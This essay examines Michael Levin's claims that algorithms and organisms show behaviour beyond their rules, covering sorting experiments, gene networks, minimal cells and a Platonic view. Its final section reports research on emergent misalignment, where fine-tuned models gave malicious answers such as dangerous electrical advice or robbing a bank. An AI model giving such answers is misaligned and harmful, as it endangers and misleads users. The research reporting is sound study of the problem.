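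The invented network learns because someone designed it to, whereas biologists wrote most of the published models to reproduce how real genes behave. In those models, the associations appeared only when somebody tested for them. These associations fit the premises of the hidden-surprise argument about as well as clustering in the sorting experiment does. They weren't entirely unexpected, though, because *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* had already proposed a model of associative learning in gene networks in 2013, with a stress such as heat in the role that pain has for an animal.

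Levin's group has also automated the search for such behaviour. *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* describes a method that records how network models respond to many stimuli, without regard to how they work inside, much as a biologist might study an unfamiliar animal. The method follows Levin's advice to experiment, although the models' equations are all available.

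### More than the sum of its genes

Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) make a larger claim in *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*. They analysed 29 network models based on experimental data, calculating each model's causal emergence before, during and after associative training. They describe causal emergence as the degree to which an integrated system is more than the sum of its parts. Training increased causal emergence in the biological networks. The networks responded to training in five ways, which didn't match the usual classifications of network structure and function but did correlate with biological categories.

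The technical idea behind "more than the sum of its parts" is more modest than Levin's strong conclusion that something besides the rules and the input contributes to what a system does, though the phrase sounds like support for it. Pigozzi and colleagues cite a framework from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, and *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* summarises its two conditions. The state of the whole system must fully determine a large-scale feature, and that feature must predict the system's future better than any subset of the parts does.

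Two lamps can illustrate this. At each step someone tosses a coin. On heads both lamps switch, from on to off or from off to on, and on tails both stay as they are. If the lamps match now, they will always match, so their matching predicts something about the future. Seeing one lamp isn't enough to tell whether they will match, but anyone who sees both can tell, so this feature adds no information to the full state. Causal emergence in this sense requires the model to determine the feature, so it can't be evidence that the model leaves the feature out.

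Pigozzi and colleagues also suggest that evolution favours the rise in causal emergence, but the sample of available networks may be unrepresentative. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* points out that researchers have published relatively few experimentally validated models, nearly all for a handful of well-studied organisms, and may prefer to publish models with interesting properties. The journal printed a correction to the Pigozzi paper in February 2026, and Levin discloses funding from a company that hopes to use the learning abilities of molecular networks in medicine.

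Whether living cells learn the way the models do is a separate question. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded a project by Levin from 2022 to 2026, describes at least six forms of learning in the standard models and says the discovery could change medicine "if verified in the lab". One possible use is to pair a powerful drug that has bad side effects with a harmless one until the harmless drug produces the response by itself.

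If that works, it will be a good argument for using the vocabulary of psychology. The equations determine how the network responds to any sequence of stimuli, but a biologist who had only the equations might never think of trying this one. Asking whether the network can learn gives a biologist a reason to try it.

### How much of the simplest cell biologists understand

A model can be fully transparent and still describe very little of a cell. *A dynamical perspective* gives the example of the developing spinal cord and brain of mammals, where 11 groups of cells form in response to chemical signals. The network that controls them may involve several dozen regulating proteins and hundreds of interactions. Yet researchers often can't find a unique solution even for a model of a handful of genes. Suppose the amount of a protein depends on the product of two rates, and measurements show that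 the product is 6. Rates of 2 and 3 would fit the data as well as rates of 1 and 6.

The gap is easiest to measure in the simplest cells biologists can grow. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison and colleagues reported JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium whose genome they had designed and built from chemicals. The genome has 473 genes, close to the fewest that will keep the cell alive and growing at a reasonable speed in a rich broth. Their first design, based largely on existing knowledge, didn't produce a living cell. They succeeded after disrupting genes one at a time to find out which the cell needed.

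The team had specified every letter of the genome but didn't know what 149 of its 473 genes did. They had no idea what 65 of these did and knew only the general type of the other 84, for example that the gene's product carries something across the cell's membrane.

The number has fallen since then. In 2019 Magdalena Antczak and colleagues used computational methods to propose functions for 66 of the 149, which left 83. That same year, Marian Breuer and colleagues counted about 90 unclear genes out of 493 in JCVI-syn3A, a sturdier version of the cell. Many of the proposed functions are based on similarities to known proteins rather than on experiments, and dozens of genes still have no convincing explanation.

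Some of these genes affect something as basic as the cell's shape. JCVI-syn3.0 divides into cells of very different shapes and sizes, whereas JCVI-syn3A, which has 19 more genes, looks much more normal. In 2021 James Pelletier and colleagues found that seven of the 19 together restored normal division. Two were known division genes, one made an enzyme that acts on an unknown substance, and four made membrane proteins of unknown function.

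Researchers have nevertheless simulated whole cells with some success. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues published a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes. It combined 28 smaller models of processes such as metabolism and DNA replication. In about 79 per cent of cases, it correctly predicted whether the cell could survive without a given gene. A 2020 model of *Escherichia coli*, a much larger bacterium, covered 43 per cent of the bacterium's well-understood genes.

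In a 2025 preprint, Zane Thornburg and colleagues went further and simulated JCVI-syn3A in space and time through a whole cell cycle of about 100 minutes. The model reproduces the cell's doubling time, its number of ribosomes (the structures that make proteins) and how long its messenger RNA lasts. Because molecules meet at random, every simulated cell turns out differently. But the researchers used microscope images to constrain how the cell grows and changes shape, so the model doesn't derive the shape from the genes alone. The model also can't include unknown gene functions.

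The simplest cell that people have built is therefore still far from having a complete model. These figures give a rough idea of how much is missing from today's models, but they don't show that a complete formal model is impossible. When Pelletier's group identified the seven genes, modellers gained facts to add, and nothing suggested that the rest couldn't be identified and added in the same way.

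### Why some organicists think life exceeds computation

Organicists hold that one can't understand an organism as an assembly of separately specified parts. Some also argue that an organism does things no computation could capture.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen gave this view its most mathematical form, especially in his book *Life Itself* (1991). A cell's enzymes turn nutrients into products. They wear out, so the cell has to replace them, and whatever replaces them wears out too. Rosen represents metabolism as a function f from nutrients to products. A repair function Φ uses a product b to make a new f, so that Φ(b) = f. Something must then make new copies of Φ, something else must replace whatever makes them, and so on.

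Rosen stops the regress by assuming that no two possible repair functions would make the same f from b. Then f and b together determine Φ, and b can turn f into a new Φ. The cell already makes b, so it needs only nutrients from outside. Everything that makes something in the cell is itself made by the cell, a condition Rosen calls closure to efficient causation. He argues that no machine can meet this condition, and concludes that an organism must have at least one model that a Turing machine can't simulate.

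Critics have disputed that the closed loop implies a limit on computation. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in 2006 that Rosen's central proof was invalid, and Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, defended the proof. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed the closed loop in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can describe exactly the functions a Turing machine can compute. The loop is therefore computable if their version captures what Rosen meant.

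Circular production needn't prevent simulation, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose enzyme X makes enzyme Y, Y makes Z, and Z makes X. Every minute, a tenth of each enzyme decays, and every ten units of it make one unit of the next. If there are 130 units of X and 100 each of Y and Z, a minute later there will be 127 of X, 103 of Y and 100 of Z. Although the enzymes depend on one another in a circle, the calculation needs only the amounts from the minute before.

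As Rosen's defenders can point out, this simulation doesn't make itself as a cell does, because a programmer wrote its rules and a computer carries them out. But a model can give a complete account of a system's steps without sharing all of the system's properties. A simulated storm, for example, may give a good forecast without making anyone wet.

The philosopher Daniel Nicholson relies more on laboratory findings. In "Is the Cell Really a Machine?" (2019), he argues that new techniques for following single molecules have undermined the view of the cell as a machine. The cell's structures constantly exchange their parts, many proteins have no fixed shape, and chance affects how molecules move and how genes act. Elsewhere he argues that a machine serves the purposes of its makers and users, whereas an organism acts to maintain itself. His evidence is strong against the idea that a cell works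 like a clock, but much weaker against formal models in general, because mathematicians have long had ways to describe random and changing systems, and the simulation of JCVI-syn3A uses them.

In "The World Is Not a Theorem" (2021), Stuart Kauffman and Andrea Roli argue that no rule generates all the possible uses of a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Old parts also gain new uses as organisms evolve, as when an air-filled organ in a fish comes to control buoyancy, and each new use makes others possible. If nobody can list these uses in advance, nobody can write down a complete set of an organism's possible states.

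Kauffman and Roli's objection bears on Gurevich's theorem, which assumes that the names for the functions and relations in a state stay fixed throughout a run. They in effect deny that evolution meets this condition. A defender of formal models can answer that the names might stay fixed at a lower level. A list of atoms and their positions would describe the fish before and after the organ changed its use, without containing the word "buoyancy". If that is right, the model doesn't explain the change but may still capture every step. However, nobody has shown that such a model of evolution exists, and nobody could run one.

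In 2024, the biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues made the related argument that an algorithm works on a problem someone has already defined, while an organism first has to pick out what matters to it from surroundings that come with no definitions. They trace this ability to the organism's need to keep rebuilding itself to stay alive. Today's models are poor at picking out what matters, but it's harder to see why no formal model of the organism's cells could reproduce that process, even if the organism itself follows no algorithm for it.

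Jaeger sees a use for mathematical models. *Genetic Causation in Complex Regulatory Systems*, which he wrote with James DiFrisco, argues that single genes are often a poor explanation of a network's overall behaviour, and recommends using properly tested dynamical models instead.

### Levin's reply to the organicists

Levin considers himself an organicist and names Rosen among his predecessors, but he thinks most organicists don't go far enough. In the Noema essay, he argues that living things exceed machine metaphors for "the exact same reason" that machines do. He says organicists who deny this have accepted the reductionists' central claim that anyone who knows a machine's parts knows everything about it. Levin also asks where a cyborg that is half human cells and half circuits would belong, and why only evolution should be able to make minds when engineers can use trial and error too.

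Bongard and Levin answer some of Nicholson's criteria. Nicholson says that machines have clear specifications. They reply that for many modern machines, such as neural networks, people can specify only the algorithm that builds them. Nicholson also says that machines are efficient, and they reply that evolved machines often aren't. They do grant one difference for now: organisms have similar abilities at many scales, from the parts of a cell to the whole body, and engineers have rarely built anything like that.

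The reply works against organicists who rely on surprise or adaptability. Models of gene networks can learn, and the designers of the synthetic cell JCVI-syn3.0 didn't know what about a third of its genes did. If surprise or adaptability shows that a system exceeds its formal models, then many engineered systems exceed theirs too.

The hidden-surprise argument works less well against Rosen, Kauffman and Jaeger, who argue from self-production and from possibilities that nobody can list, rather than from surprise. Bubble sort doesn't make its own rules, and anyone can list every order that its numbers could take. So an organicist can accept that the sorting experiment surprised people and still deny that an organism would surprise them for the same reason. People didn't foresee what the sorting experiment would show, whereas Rosen claims that even unlimited calculation wouldn't be enough to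 account for an organism.

Organicists can also say that an engineered system would be an organism if it made and maintained itself, whatever its materials, so they don't have to hold that only evolution can produce life. This view gives them a way to approach Levin's cyborg. Levin largely agrees with the weaker claim that life is unlike the machines people have made so far, though he expects that claim to stop being true before long.

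The tadpole, xenobot and network experiments do not provide the kind of evidence the stronger claim needs. An organicist would have to identify something a cell does that no rule could determine, even probabilistically, however many facts about the cell the modeller had. If a future model of JCVI-syn3A included the function of every gene and still failed, that would lend the claim some support, but a critic could always suspect a missing fact, as sceptics do with the tadpoles.

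## Three explanations of behaviour that no rule mentions

People can agree about every line of a program and every step of its run and still disagree about where behaviour that the program doesn't mention comes from. Bubble sort makes as many swaps as its input has inversions, or pairs of items in the wrong order, although none of its instructions mentions this. On what one could call the ignorance view, the rules entail this equality, and it surprises people only because they haven't worked it out. On the pattern view, the equality is a real feature of the run, but it shows up only at a level of description that the rules don't use. Levin holds a Platonic view, on which such patterns belong to a non-physical space and enter the world through physical things, including computers.

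### Surprise as ignorance

The ignorance view claims that the rules, the input and the order of turns allow exactly one run, so nothing else helps determine what happens. This doesn't imply that a clever enough programmer would foresee everything. For example, the table of the five-state Busy Beaver machine determined its number of steps long before anybody knew that number.

Levin's best challenge to the ignorance view, from the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, is to ask when the computation behind a xenobot's abilities was done. Evolution did it for the frog over millions of years of selection, but there had never been any xenobots. A defender of the ignorance view can answer that a system does the computation as it runs. The five-state machine reaches its step count by taking the steps, without anyone having worked out the number in advance. In the same way, frog cells do the physical work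 of sticking together and beating their cilia each time a xenobot forms.

Levin also objects that if creatures have abilities that selection did not favour, evolution explains less about why they have these features and not others. That is true, but biologists already accept it for by-products. Selection favoured haemoglobin because it carries oxygen, and its red colour is a by-product that chemistry explains.

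The ignorance view explains less well why some descriptions are so useful. In his 1981 essay "True Believers", the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, they predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords. Nothing he does surprises them, but they don't see that he could have placed the same order in many other ways, with different words or movements, and had the same effect on the market.

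### Dennett's gliders

Dennett later gave an account of what they miss. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he proposed that a pattern exists in some data if there is a way of describing the data that is shorter than listing every element. It doesn't matter whether anybody has found the shorter description. His main example is the Game of Life, in which a glider goes through these stages:

```
step 0   step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4
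.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

Cells in this game switch on and off but never move. At step 4, however, the shape from step 0 reappears one square further down and to the right, and it is natural to say that a glider has moved.

Describing the grid in terms of gliders saves a great deal of work. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, a full list of cells takes a million bits for each step. If the grid holds only one glider, about 24 bits are enough: 20 for its position and 4 for its direction and stage. Finding its position after 400 steps takes 400 million updates if you work cell by cell, but with gliders you only have to shift each coordinate by 100. Another pattern, called an eater, can destroy a glider in four steps and then recover its own shape. Dennett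 imagines a chess computer built out of gliders and similar parts. One could predict its next move by asking what a good player would do, without looking at the cells.

Such shortcuts can fail. If there is debris in the glider's path, the easy prediction is wrong and one has to go back to calculating cell by cell. Dennett thinks people accept this risk all the time in exchange for easier predictions, and that two people may reasonably make the trade differently. Faced with the same noisy data, one may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and the other a complicated pattern with few. He doesn't think there has to be a further fact about which of them is right. A critic could object that this makes the reality of a pattern partly a matter of taste. The objection has some force for noisy patterns, but it doesn't apply to the rule about inversions, which has no exceptions.

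Dennett's test also shows roughly how strong the clustering in the sorting experiment was. If two rules are scattered at random among 100 numbers, listing which rule each number follows takes 100 bits. At the peak of the averaged curves, about 60 per cent of neighbours matched. Listing whether each number matches the one before it, with a shorter code for matches because they are more common, saves about three bits, so the clustering is real but faint. For a single moment of one run, explaining the code would take more space than the code saved. It saves space overall only when used across many runs.

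A pattern can be well defined without being useful. Dennett's joke example is the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a planet's centre of gravity, but nobody can predict anything with it. The index that Zhang and colleagues call delayed gratification is a better predictor than Dennett's point, but a much worse one than the inversion count.

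On the pattern view, the rules of the Game of Life determine everything that happens on the grid, since a glider does nothing that the cells don't do. But they leave some of it unexplained, because someone who never groups cells into gliders will not see why so many different grids end in the same way.

### Causal emergence and a four-state table

In 2013, the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi made the bolder claim that a coarse description of a system can contain more information about causes than a complete description of its smallest parts.

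Their measure, effective information, comes from an imagined experiment. Somebody sets a system to each of its states equally often and notes the state that follows. Effective information is the amount that the later state reveals about the earlier setting, in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. For a deterministic system it equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of settings that lead to a given later state and the sum covers all the later states. Take a system with four states, and put the first three in a group called "low":

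| Setting | Next state | Group set | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | low | low |
| B | A | low | low |
| C | A | low | low |
| D | D | high | high |

If the four states are set equally often, A follows three quarters of the time and D one quarter, so the effective information is −(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼), or about 0.81 bits. If the two groups are set equally often, each follows half the time, and the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description scores higher even though it leaves out which low state the system is in. Hoel and his co-authors call this causal emergence. It happens here because the differences between A, B and C have no effect on what comes next.

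Anyone with the four-state table can work out what each group will do, so the groups add nothing that the table lacks. The extra 0.19 bits come from a change in how often the experimenter uses each setting. "High" contains only D, so setting the groups equally often means choosing D half the time instead of a quarter of the time. If the experimenter chose D half the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each, the detailed description would also score 1 bit. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, guarantees that grouping cannot raise the score if the settings keep the same frequencies.

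Hoel's later account, published in 2017, partly accommodates this. He compares a system to a communication channel and a coarse description to a code that makes better use of the channel. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that the equal frequencies have nothing to do with the system under study. They also argued that setting a group can be ambiguous. Suppose that B led to D instead of A. The result of "Set the system to low" would then depend on whether the experimenter happened to choose B. The measure averages over such cases. The philosopher Joe Dewhurst concluded in 2021 that effective information supports causal emergence only as a claim about what people can know.

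That criticism seems slightly too harsh. Whether A, B and C lead to the same state is a fact about the system, and a good grouping reflects it. But the measure can't show that a system does anything its detailed rules don't determine, because we calculate the coarse score from those rules.

### Levin's Platonic view

Levin thinks people should look for an additional source of such patterns. He set out the idea in *Ingressing Minds*, a 2025 preprint, and has since developed it in talks and interviews. On this view, cells, robots and computers are interfaces to a structured, non-physical space, and the patterns that appear depend on which interface somebody builds. He calls the space Platonic because many mathematicians think they discover truths that already exist, though he doesn't claim to follow Plato closely.

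Levin's argument starts from explanation. In *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence*, a talk that opened a symposium on the subject, he uses the example of cicadas that come out of the ground every 13 or 17 years. Biologists explain that these periods make it hard for predators with shorter cycles to keep in step. The numbers 13 and 17 are special because they are prime, and to learn why they are prime, one has to ask a mathematician. Levin thinks that wherever people keep asking why, they end up in mathematics.

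Levin then argues that these truths don't depend on the physical world. One could imagine every constant of physics being set differently at the Big Bang, but not a different value for the number e, which is about 2.718 and appears in many kinds of steady growth. Mathematical truths affect the physical world without being affected by it, since the cicadas would have kept different periods if the primes had been different. He concludes that non-physical facts already shape physical events, and did so even in Newton's universe.

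The last step is the most speculative. If the space contains facts about triangles and primes, it may also contain more active patterns, including ways of solving problems and whole minds. Closer To Truth's *Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* presents the framework as a theory of consciousness. For programs, under this framework, theories of algorithms describe only the "front end", in this case the sorting rules, while clustering and delayed gratification come from the space through that front end.

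Levin thinks the usual alternative is to call such behaviour emergent, a word he considers little more than "a measure of surprise". In the Fridman interview he describes a "big book of emergence" in which scientists write down each odd fact they find. He finds this pessimistic because it treats the facts as a random collection rather than an ordered space that people can explore.

The complaint is fair about some uses of "emergence", but neither Bedau's weak emergence nor Hoel's causal emergence refers to surprise. People can also look for order among surprising facts without placing those facts in another realm. The proof about inversions, for instance, explains several facts about bubble sort at once.

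A better example, and one of Levin's favourites, comes from the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum, who studied formulas such as x → rx(1 − x), a simple model of a population from one year to the next. When r passes 3, the population starts to alternate between two sizes. At about 3.4495 it starts to cycle through four sizes, at 3.5441 through eight, and at 3.5644 through sixteen. The gaps between these values are 0.4495, 0.0946 and 0.0203, so each gap is between four and five times as long as the next. As the doublings continue, the ratio approaches 4.669. Feigenbaum found that other formulas gave the same number.

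For a while this was the sort of fact that would go into Levin's book. Then mathematicians explained it. If one repeatedly zooms in on the doublings, all formulas whose graph has a single ordinary rounded hump come to resemble the same formula, so their other details no longer affect the ratio. Oscar Lanford published a computer-assisted proof in 1982. If the top of the hump is flatter, as it is for a fourth power, the ratio is about 7.28 instead. So the constant depends on the rule only through the shape of the top of the hump, which many rules share.

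*Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026), a critique of Levin's preprint, argues that universal patterns are a sign of deep constraints and don't need a transcendent origin. Levin could reply that nobody chose the mathematics of the constraint either. He would be right, but this shifts the dispute from programs to what mathematical truths are. He acknowledges that there are other views of mathematics and says only that Platonism makes the most sense to him.

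### What a rerun leaves to explain

If somebody records the order of turns in a mixed sorting run and repeats the run with the same code, input and order, the same clusters will form and break up at the same moments. The rules, the input and the order are therefore enough to determine which pattern appears. A proof already explains why these rules lead to this pattern, without the Platonic space that Levin could invoke. Someone who has followed the proof about inversions can still ask where the theorem exists when nobody is thinking about it, but no answer would change any prediction about bubble sort.

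Levin's strongest reply is about information. He often shows an intricate, organic-looking image called a Halley plot. To draw one, a program treats each point as a starting guess for a solution of an equation such as z³ + 7 = 0. It improves the guess repeatedly with a fixed formula, then colours the point according to the outcome. From −2, for example, one improvement gives −1.9130, very close to the solution −1.9129. Levin says the formula doesn't contain enough bits for all the detail in the image and must be a pointer to something richer.

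A program of a few hundred characters can exactly reproduce a picture of a million points in three colours, which would take about 1.6 million bits to store point by point. The picture therefore holds very little information by the usual mathematical measure, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The program doesn't contain the finished calculation, so it has to do millions of steps of arithmetic. Levin considers this answer and says it would be an insane level of compression. The compression is extreme, but nothing forbids it. Unlike compressed data, a pointer is useful only to a machine that looks up what it points to, and the program never looks anything up. By Dennett's test, the picture is a real pattern because a short formula produces it.

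The space itself might change. In *A Dialogue with Michael Levin*, the philosopher Matthew Segall reports that Levin doubts whether any forms are eternal and suspects that even mathematical structures may shift over very long periods. If the forms never change, they can't make two runs of the same code on the same input differ, and there is no such difference to explain. If they do change, the same code might one day run differently on the same input. That would be remarkable evidence for Levin if people could rule out a faulty processor, but nobody has seen it happen.

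Levin suspects that machines could even get useful computation from the space without doing additional work for it. He regards clustering as a hint of this, because no extra steps in the program produce it. In that sense bubble sort also calculates the number of inversions without extra steps, but obtaining the number requires adding a counter, which takes one step per swap.

A program that always sorted 100 different numbers with only 524 comparisons would be stronger evidence. A method that gets information about the numbers only by comparing two at a time needs at least 525 comparisons for some orders, since 524 yes-or-no answers can't distinguish all the possible orders. The program would therefore have to be getting information from somewhere else. But no program that follows its rules can always sort them with 524, and Levin accepts that his sorting programs follow theirs.

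Segall also reports that Levin described preliminary work suggesting that computation in the space might use no energy in the physical world. Low energy use wouldn't by itself point to another realm, because physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but, in theory, none for a calculation that erases nothing.

### Do mathematical truths cause anything?

The Platonic view requires mathematical truths to have effects as well as to exist. Many philosophers who believe in numbers deny that they have effects, or any place or date. In 2005 the philosopher Alan Baker argued that numbers exist, on the grounds that the best explanation of the cicadas' periods refers to them, but he didn't argue that primes act on insects. Chris Daly and Simon Langford replied in 2009 that numbers in such explanations only label physical quantities, in this case lengths of time.

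The physical explanation is that predators ate more of the cicadas whose emergence often coincided with a predator's peak. Predators that peak every 4 years meet a 12-year cicada each time it emerges, but a 13-year cicada only once in 52 years. Counted in months, the 13-year period is 156, which is not prime, yet the same insects survive. A defender of Baker can answer that years are the natural unit for an insect that lives by the seasons. Even so, it was predators that thinned out the other cicadas.

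In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin answers the charge that his Platonic patterns have no effects by giving two definitions of a cause, both of which he thinks the patterns meet. Under the first, A causes B if A is the most insightful explanation of why B happened rather than something else. Under the second, which he takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, A causes B if changing A would have changed B.

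The second definition fits badly with the rest of Levin's argument. He places e and the primes outside the physical world because nothing could change them. Pearl's method is to set one variable to a new value, leave the rest of the model alone and see what follows. One can do this with the number of predators, but nobody can describe a world in which 13 isn't prime and the rest of arithmetic stays as it is. Some philosophers think that statements about impossible situations can be non-trivially true, so Levin's remark about the cicadas may still make sense, but Pearl's method doesn't support it.

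The first definition is easy to meet: the inversion theorem is the most insightful explanation of why bubble sort makes six swaps on 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, so by this definition it causes them. But a defender of the ignorance view can accept that without believing in another realm. Levin admits that the definition also makes causes depend on what people find insightful, and he considers this an advantage. But it is hard to reconcile with his complaint that calling something emergent only means that people failed to expect it.

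He also argues, more concretely, that an algorithm controls how electrons move through a chip even though it isn't a physical thing, and jokes that no software company would hire someone who thought otherwise. The example supports the pattern view well. Programmers get different results by changing the algorithm. They do this by changing charges in a memory chip, and no one has a comparable way of changing e.

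Levin's answer to an old objection has the same difficulty. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked René Descartes how a non-physical mind could move a physical body. Levin replies that mathematics already affects the physical world in this way, so minds raise no new problem. This reply works only if mathematical truths act on physical things. If they only describe how things must fit together, mathematics is not a precedent for minds acting on bodies.

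Levin says evolution gets "free lunches" from mathematics. To make a triangle of a certain shape, it has to find only two of the angles, because geometry fixes the third. If two angles are 50 and 60 degrees, the third must be 70. But this holds only on a flat surface. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and the other two a quarter of the way round the equator from each other has three right angles. Whether a growing tissue gets the third angle free therefore depends on its physical shape. On a flat surface, any two angles determine the third, so there were never three separate angles to find.

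Even a sympathetic reader may give the patterns a smaller role than Levin does. Segall interprets him through the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who used "ingression" for the way a form enters an actual event. For Whitehead, as Segall explains, forms are only possibilities, and actual events determine which of them become real. Segall asked whether agency lies in the pattern or in whatever takes it up. Levin placed agency in the pattern but added that "we are the patterns", and he resisted the idea that agency has a single location.

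### The twenty-year map

Levin wants his view to be judged by its results. In the 2025 Fridman interview, he invited people to come back in twenty years. He hopes that by then engineers will have a map of the space that they can use to work out what kind of body to build for a given behaviour, and that researchers can use to explain why some behaviours appear while others never do. If the patterns are so jumbled that nobody has made any progress in linking them to the bodies that show them, he will accept that he was wrong.

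Levin deserves credit for saying that "zero progress" would count as failure, but that bar is too low because researchers have already made some progress. In his symposium talk, he describes changing the electrical state of flatworms so that they regrow heads shaped like those of other species. A collection of such results would be the beginning of a map.

Success wouldn't favour the Platonic view over its rivals either. Dennett would expect a good map wherever systems have real patterns, and on the ignorance view one can exist wherever somebody can do the mathematics. The inversion theorem is a small map of this sort, and it covers sorting methods nobody has written yet.

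When Fridman asked whether the space is an actual place or just an effective model, Levin answered that models are all anyone has and the only question is how good they are. If he means this, it is hard to say what he and a defender of the pattern view disagree about, since both would build the same model and use it in the same way.

A map could decide between the two views if it correctly predicted something that a complete model of the physical system got wrong. This can't happen with a sorting program, because the complete model is the program with its input and order of turns, and running it gives the right answer by definition. It could happen with xenobots or flatworms, but nobody has a complete model of either. If the map did better than the best available model, a sceptic would say the model was missing a mechanism.

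## What follows from calling a system "just an algorithm"

Levin presents the sorting experiment as a warning about AI. In an interview with Thought Economics, he recalls an AI developer telling him, "it's just linear algebra, I wrote it, I know what it does". He answers that people don't even know what bubble sort does. In his Noema essay, he advises readers never to hire an AI engineer who thinks that building a system and understanding its pieces is enough to know what it can do.

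The person who spoke to Levin claimed that the system runs only on linear algebra and that its maker knows what it does. The word "just" makes the second claim seem to follow from the first.

### When "just" is safe

"It's just bubble sort" is a good answer to someone who asks whether the program might swap two neighbours that are already in order, because the rules fix every step and none allows this. It also answers someone who suspects that something besides the rules and the input affects the run. The word "just" is appropriate if "complete" means complete about steps or about consequences.

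"Just an algorithm" is a poor answer to someone who asks how many swaps a sorting program will need for a list, whether another program could learn about the data by timing the sort, or why no other method that swaps neighbouring items needs fewer swaps. So "just" is unsafe if it means that knowing the algorithm is enough to predict what the system will do, describe it physically or explain its behaviour.

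People also say "just an algorithm" to dismiss a worry about harm. This wrongly assumes that simple rules can't do much damage. A rule as short as "if the water passes three metres, open the gate" can flood a valley.

### Who wrote the weights

For a language model, "I wrote it" is only partly true. Engineers write the program that uses the model's numerical weights to score each possible next token, but they don't write the weights themselves. The weights come from training code, also written by engineers, which adjusts them until the scores fit a large set of examples.

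A model with a single weight, w, shows the difference. It multiplies any input x by w. The training code starts with w at 0 and, after each example, changes w by half the error times x. If every example pairs the input 1 with the answer 2, w goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. The model then doubles its input, so it answers 10 with 20, although no example contained a 10. If the examples pair 1 with 3 instead, the same code produces a model that triples its input, even though neither the training code nor the model's formula specifies doubling or tripling.

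A large language model has billions of weights, and its owner can print every one. If the weights, the input and the order of the additions are fixed, and tokens are chosen without randomness, the arithmetic determines each answer. Yet nobody could tell from reading the printout how the model will answer a question about money. Levin tells Thought Economics that if six lines of bubble sort can surprise people, one should imagine what goes on in a model with a trillion weights. Two discoveries from 2025 make it possible to check what kind of surprises such models contain.

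### Bad advice about cars

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that would have led users to electrocute themselves. The team named this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it didn't appear when the researchers fine-tuned on secure code, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

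In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, then a set of correct answers, a set of obviously wrong answers and a set of subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it with 44 questions. Wrong answers on any of the subjects made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about cars gave a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

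Later experiments measured how often this happens. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, with 168 questions from outside the training subject and eight answers to each. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between 16.67 and 35 per cent across several models and subjects, and very few misaligned answers after fine-tuning on good data.

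These percentages depend on the questions, the program that grades the answers and its cut-off for "misaligned". Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore built a broader test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways, so a single percentage is a poor guide to what a given model will do.

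Researchers partly understand why fine-tuning a model on bad advice about cars also affects its advice about money. Wang and colleagues used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity down into about 2.1 million simpler features. Ten of these had an especially strong influence on misaligned answers, and the most effective was one they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models removed most of the misalignment. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused.

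Wang and colleagues think the effect surprises people because they describe the training in one set of concepts, such as writing insecure code, and its result in another, such as being generally evil. This is a gap in explanation, like the one the engineer with the face scanner had. Someone who has only the weights lacks a term like "persona" that would connect the two subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the relevant structure is already in the model before fine-tuning. The effect also seems partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the internal activity that test questions produced before fine-tuning to predict how well-behaved the answers would be afterwards. Domingues and colleagues still regard the cause as open, because researchers have supported each explanation with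 different models and data.

Emergent misalignment is good evidence for Levin's modest conclusion, because people who knew the training code and had chosen every example didn't expect the result and found it by testing. It doesn't give the same support to his strong conclusion. In the Thought Economics interview, Levin says that sorting algorithms do things people "did not train them to do", and that competencies therefore have "another source". People didn't train the fine-tuned model to give advice about robbing banks in the sense that nobody intended it. But the training did produce that advice, since the controls with good answers lack it and a few hundred more examples remove it.

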